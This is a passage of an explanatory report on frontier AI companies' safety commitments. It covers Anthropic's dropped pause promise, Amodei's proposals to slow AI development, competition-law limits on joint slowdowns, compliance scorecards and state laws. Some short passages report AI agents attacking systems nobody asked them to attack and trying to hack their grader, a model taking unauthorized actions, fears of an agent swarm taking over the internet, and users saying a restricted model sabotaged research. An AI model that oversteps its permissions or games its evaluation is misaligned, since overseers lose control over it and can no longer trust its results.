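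They also think Anthropic's argument should have led it to push harder for regulation, because if no company can be careful alone without falling behind, only common rules will solve the problem. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would have been a small burden. Outside review of its risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

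Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the exception had always made its promise to pause conditional. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They also value its reports on unreleased models, which no other frontier company was producing in such a structured way.

They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had less reason to do so, since their clauses already allowed for careless rivals. A large developer can't easily hide a weakened framework, because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

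### Was the old promise ever a constraint?

Many critics see the episode as proof that the promise was empty. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The commenter also reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed in the promise, though another reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had called it empty in advance. In November 2026 the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe also cited the dropped promise.

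The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic warned that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do a junior researcher's job, a threshold that would have obliged it to write a safety case. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. In its defence, Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

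The policy did constrain Anthropic to some extent. The company built its biological-weapons filters largely because the policy required them, and Karnofsky doubts that it would have made them as robust otherwise. The filters took work from many teams and annoyed some customers. A company will keep this kind of promise as long as the burden of keeping it is smaller than the embarrassment of breaking it. The filters were a small enough burden, but a pause that might have lasted years was not. Unfortunately, the safeguards against the worst dangers are likely to be the burdensome ones. Each broken promise also makes the next one less believable, which weakens the trust that matching clauses depend on.

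Anthropic has paused some work since dropping the promise. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports pauses in training and releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company stopped altogether. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. So a company can slow down without having promised to. But its rivals can't count on a pause that the company may end whenever it chooses, and they have promised nothing in return.

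## Agreeing to slow down together, and competition law

In 2026, several chief executives of leading AI companies endorsed the idea of a joint slowdown. But competition law forbids most agreements among rivals to hold back their products, and a good motive is often no defence.

### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and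 Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed such tools with the White House.

The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies gave up little by endorsing it. But the missing tools are a real obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic's research institute had recently said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that yet.

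On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

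He wasn't proposing to halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
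2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements for the last step. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

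Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because after that Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones, though this is only a rough guide to that lead. If the lead is anywhere near that size, the second step can't provide the year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from export controls that slow China down, or from an agreement with Beijing, which is probably why he wants both.

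### What the other executives endorsed

According to Berkowitz, the other executives replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said of the essay that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

None of them named a speed, a date or a way to measure either. Altman made the most concrete promise a few days later, when he called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who wasn't part of this exchange, had argued in July that giving many people access to powerful AI was itself a safeguard.

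The companies were also talking privately. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety standards for decades. Such talks could lead to a joint safety body, but *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) mentions only partnerships, not an agreed limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

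### The speed limit in Part 2

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from what companies should agree on to what the law should require. He wants a federal law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He thinks federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

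The speed limit would be a waiting period after a company trains a new frontier model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. This would interrupt the cycle in which companies immediately use each model to develop its successor, and would give people time to study the model before it shaped the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports, and may lengthen the wait later.

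Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per AI generation hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster, 14 days' work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would delay progress by 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. A fixed waiting period therefore slows progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is sensible, but a 14-day wait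 would slow it so little that it is more useful as a trial. Amodei calls it a small first step and an experiment.

### What has changed since September

Anthropic has done the most. Besides pausing general releases, it began working with embedded evaluators and delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

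Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The White House accord also requires six companies to hire outside auditors. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

By early December there was still no common limit on the pace of AI development, no federal law of the kind Amodei wants, and no exemption from competition law. Companies that slowed down did so separately, which is legally safer than coordinating, but none of them can count on the others to keep going slowly.

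Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning of trading proves little, but investors didn't treat a delay of several weeks as a disaster.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

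Agreements among competitors to limit output are normally in the second group. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because rivals would be promising each other to stop developing and releasing products.

The companies could ask a court to use the rule of reason anyway. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to a limit on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless the teams agree on some things, though the NCAA still lost. AI companies would have a weaker case for using it, since they can make their products without an agreement.

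A safety defense might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant can't win by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the case for pacing comes close to that argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

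European law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is anticompetitive, the European Commission doesn't have to prove harmful effects. The article expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development, or investment", a description that fits a slowdown in AI research. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and a deal made in California can fall under the ban if it affects the European market.

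Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any restriction if they can meet four conditions. The agreement must bring technical or economic progress or better production or distribution, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. A pause might meet these conditions in theory, but the companies would have to prove that it does.

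In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would differ because the companies would be holding back the dangerous product rather than a safeguard. But the case shows that rivals can form an illegal cartel by agreeing to limit technical development, even if they don't discuss prices.

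### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to a slowdown in AI, so this ranking is an inference from older cases:

| What the companies do together | Legal risk | What increases the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Low | Revealing release dates, prices or research plans |
| Adopt a test standard | Low to moderate | Shutting out smaller firms, or building in a long delay |
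| Delay a release | High | Holding back models that have passed their tests |
| Cap training compute | Very high | Leaving the cap in place regardless of any test |

Companies that warn one another about safety flaws don't compete any less. The two American competition agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal trouble, and the same reasoning fits many AI flaws. The legal risk rises if a company also says that repairs will delay its launch until March, because its rivals could then relax their own schedules. Fear of liability also discourages lawful cooperation, as Felstead argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

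With a common test standard, each company can still release a model as soon as it passes. A company that gets better at safety work gets to market sooner, so the standard may even encourage competition. But if large companies design a test that only they can afford, they are keeping out challengers. And if the test is designed to take at least 90 days, a court might treat it as an agreement to delay releases.

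A joint delay withholds products that customers would have bought. Suppose company A delays its model because it failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and companies B and C delay theirs too. A could defend its delay as ordinary caution, but B and C would find theirs harder to defend if their models had passed.

A cap on training compute would work like a production quota. It would limit every future model, including those that turned out to be harmless, and would stop a company in second place from overtaking the leader by spending more. It is also the easiest of the four to express as a number, which would help with enforcement but also count heavily against the companies in court.

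### An effective pact is easy to prove

Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

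The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

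Competition law discourages the features that make an agreement last. In repeated-game models of cooperation, an agreement lasts longer when companies can detect cheating quickly and punish it. But inspection reports and penalty clauses are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. A vague pledge therefore carries less legal risk, but companies are less likely to keep it.

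Even a public offer to cooperate can be risky. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition agencies, has acted against companies that merely invited rivals to collude, including one that did so on a call with investors. A competitor clause in which a company says it will delay if its rivals do could look similar, although the company can argue that it is just publishing its safety policy.

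Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the companies made their agreement "in public". They also use Amodei's request for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

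According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are paying subscribers. It would be hard for the plaintiffs to show that the executives agreed to a course of action rather than just shared an opinion, because they never publicly settled on how much to slow down. It would also be hard to show that subscribers lost something, perhaps better models that they would otherwise have had by now. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, but he was talking about safety, which companies can lawfully discuss. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of AI development at all.

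### Legal ways to coordinate

Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies can describe a plan before acting on it and ask whether the department currently intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would make a test standard or an information exchange much safer. It would offer weaker protection for a joint delay, because it wouldn't bind the courts, the states or private plaintiffs.

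General guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on what new ones should contain. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants the agencies to presume that genuine joint AI research is good for competition if it is limited to work such as testing and validation. This presumption would cover shared safety research but not a promise to stop other research.

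Congress could also grant an exemption from competition law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited one for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Their colleagues have reportedly added it to a defence bill. It mainly protects the safest kind of cooperation, so it wouldn't allow companies to slow down together. The companies asked for a broad exemption that would allow this, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

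A less familiar option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition suits. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But using it to slow AI development would require a president who wanted the companies to slow down, and Trump has so far opposed strong restrictions.

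The most secure route would be a law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, because each would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind companies that prefer to stay out of a compact. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would work this way, which makes his November proposal legally simpler than an agreement among companies. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, and Kitson reports that the chances of any AI legislation before the end of 2026 are slim.

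### Would China gain?

Amodei partly accepts David Sacks's objection that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, since he wants to slow down only as far as America's lead allows. The rest of his reply, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In his view, then, export controls make it possible for America to slow down without adversaries catching up.

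Another reply, from the essay *America First*, is that foreign developers of open-weight models may depend so heavily on American progress that slowing the American companies would slow them too. That is plausible for developers who learn from published methods or train on the outputs of American models. But the essay calls the argument speculative, and these developers could keep catching up for months using what is already available.

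It also suggests that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress as much, which would preserve the American lead. Slower releases would do little about recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, because it happens inside the companies.

Sacks also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their proposals were just a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This was a fair test of sincerity, and competition law is no excuse for failing it, because it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic has since partly met the challenge. But a company that declines to go first may be sincere, because in a stag hunt it can want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing so alone.

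### Would the leaders capture the rules?

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules or regulators to serve its own interests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made this charge most clearly in September, when he said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He added that an exemption from competition law as well should make everyone "deeply suspicious", though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Critics of big business agree with him, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

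In a post archived by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic replies that the company tries to design rules that burden leading companies and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic has also argued for stricter testing of frontier models than of weaker ones.

That answer works well for small start-ups, but less well for a large company close behind the leaders. The effect on such a company depends on how the slowdown is designed. A waiting period applies each time a company trains a new frontier model, so it restrains the leader first, whereas a cap on compute set at the leader's current level would mainly restrain the companies trying to overtake it. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise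 makes the plan acceptable to a company worried about losing its place, but a competition regulator would object to an agreement that preserves every company's position.

### Can companies police themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and his concern didn't stop the company from going public. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

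Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them well, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop a huge fraud.

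METR's record at Anthropic partly supports both sides. METR has published findings the company might not have wanted to hear, but Anthropic has redacted much of its evidence.

Amodei's best reply is that he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. A law could have the companies pay into a common fund, let a public agency choose the evaluators, and bar evaluators for several years from joining a company they had inspected. This would deal with most of Karpf's practical complaints, but he also objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. He would rather have the FTC use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. But lawsuits usually come after the damage is done, and if the damage is catastrophic, a fine can't undo it.

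## Whether companies have kept their commitments

AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that were easy to keep or made good publicity. Their record is worse or unknown on promises that slowed a release or concerned things outsiders can't see. Since January 2026, some of these promises have also been legally binding.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025), which scored all 16 companies that accepted the eight White House commitments.

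Researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company secures its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks didn't count, and neither did anything published after 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

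OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap, since the Forum's members are also large developers with more to report.

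The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Testing by internal and external teams | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
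| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study scores Palantir at zero on weight security in one place and at 100% in another. Whichever score is right, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Companies showed the same preference for easy promises in their public reporting. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published the results of safety evaluations.

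### What a low score proves

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to report to the public, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it has not kept a promise when companies that keep that promise usually say so. As an invented example, suppose that 50 out of 100 companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, and that ten of them describe it publicly. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 (44%) still have a programme. Now suppose that 50 out of 100 pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and that 48 of them advertise it, because the scheme works only if people know about it. Of the 52 silent companies, only two (4%) have such a scheme. This is why the zeros for third-party reporting are much more damaging than the zeros for weight security. Wang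 and colleagues accept that describing security in full could weaken it, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three security questions publicly, so the others could probably say more.

Some companies were also scored on commitments that didn't fit the work they do. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for marking such output, while companies that largely don't develop models got zeros for failing to protect model weights. Each of the 30 questions counts equally toward the overall percentage, so a company with no weight security could still score 90%.

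High scores can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because a company that already ran a bug bounty in 2022 would get the same points as one that started a bounty because of its pledge.

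Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did about each part of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its promises with its actions. The current version lists bug bounties for the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and several channels for employees to report concerns. A page like this makes a company's claims easier to check, though the company still decides what counts as keeping a promise.

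### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to score, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that signatories were still joining the list three days before the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what all 20 published:

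| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework around the time of the summit | Nvidia |
| Draft by the summit, final version late | xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI promised to finish its draft within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the final version in August.

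Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks, a better result than it looks because the twelve include all the leading American developers. Inflection had largely stopped competing before it signed, as Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. The worst gap is in China, where none of the three signatories published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

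Signatories had also promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, but the index found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A company like that has met the Seoul deadline with a framework that leaves it in full control of its launches.

### Models released before their safety reports

The White House commitments of July 2023 included a report on each significant new model, with the results of safety evaluations. Seoul added a more general promise of transparency. In 2025 three leading developers released important products first and published the safety documents later or not at all:

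| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days |

Probably the clearest breach was Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. The model was one of the strongest in the world at the time, so the pledge covered it. Google said the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available, but the public could already use it, and the pledge had no exception for experiments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

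OpenAI has a better excuse for not publishing a separate report on GPT-4.1. It said the model wasn't at the frontier and didn't need one. The 2023 White House commitments did cover only models more powerful than those already available, so the missing report reflects a loophole in the commitments more than a breach of them. xAI never joined those commitments, so Grok 4 can be judged only against the vaguer promise the company made in Seoul.

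Even a three-week delay matters, because companies have a strong incentive to launch quickly but little to finish the paperwork soon afterwards. Customers had also started to build products on these models before anyone outside the companies could read how the developers had tested them.

### The ratings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the best-known ratings of company safety practice. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

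| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Reviewers gave some credit for research and monitoring but called the efforts "entirely inadequate".

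They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Ratings based on current practice can hide such changes. Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous edition even though it had dropped its best-known commitment between the two editions.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. The panel is therefore likely to grade strictly, which affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for business software but much weaker when anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities.

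Companies also score higher on the index for disclosing more, as in the White House study. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, and they took the bottom four places. Some of them may do more safety work than they disclose. But rivals have no reason to match precautions that a company refuses to describe, so the low grades are a fair measure of how much trust these companies have earned.

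### Restraint that cost money

Companies have sometimes accepted delays or lost business for the sake of safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it in August. Moonshot released a strong open-weight model on the day OpenAI announced the delay.

Anthropic has the most examples of restraint. In 2026 it withheld its most powerful model from the general public for months, and in November it paused new general releases. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models.

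Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A company spokesperson says in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) that Anthropic limited some of the model's AI-research skills during training. One was writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI efficiently. The software developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude sabotaged research work and said he had built a tool that sends such work to rival models.

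This is how competition discourages caution, since the customer can get the missing skill elsewhere within minutes. One annoyed user is too little evidence to estimate lost revenue, however. Anthropic may also have mixed motives, because a model that is bad at AI research is less useful to other AI developers, including its competitors.

Restraint can also conflict with openness. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it initially obscured when safeguards were affecting the model's answers. After researchers complained, a spokesperson apologised and told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are a poor way to build trust between rivals, because outsiders can't tell whether a model is deliberately limited or just worse at the task.

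None of these companies has published an estimate of what it lost by being cautious. Most of the delays they chose lasted weeks or months, and the companies that accepted them were near the front of the race, where a short delay is easiest to absorb.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

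The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some want to stop the development of superintelligence, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want AI to develop as fast as possible. They disagree on a remedy but agree that Anthropic's image doesn't match its conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

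Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges from CAIS's announcement, and they vary in strength:

- **Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.** This describes a real tension, but Anthropic never promised to stay out of the race. Its founders argued from the start that careful developers should be at the front.
- **It weakened its safety policy in February.** This is true. The statement's word "quietly" is unfair, though, since Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons.
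- **It lobbied to weaken safety bills.** The record is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened a Californian bill, SB 1047, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it backed SB 53. The statement itself makes a different accusation, that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had graded nine companies and given Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, and David Krueger, one of the experts who did the grading, both signed the statement, which is consistent with so low a grade. The statement singles out Anthropic, although its rivals are racing too, on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

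Anthropic has defended its record in general terms. Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, Anthropic had pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The July ratings support the comparison with other companies. Neither response addresses the charge that Anthropic dropped a promise when it became inconvenient.

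The statement was also a test of whether damage to a company's reputation works as a penalty, and the penalty seems to have been small. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion, but there is no sign that the statement contributed to the fall.

### Promises that are now law

Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest in design. Several governments have started to attach penalties to these commitments.

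California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its main requirements are that developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish a safety framework, and a safety report no later than the release of a new frontier model. A three-week delay in publishing the report, like Google's in 2025, would now be illegal for a model the law covers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

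The law's most original rule is that a large developer must follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and also for materially false statements by a company about how it manages catastrophic risk. A voluntary promise therefore becomes binding once the company puts it in its framework.

Under the Californian law, the company still writes its own framework and can openly weaken it, so a careful company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

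Even a binding framework can be hard to enforce, and a company that writes its own rules can benefit when they are ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

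New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies the same revenue threshold and requires developers to publish a framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

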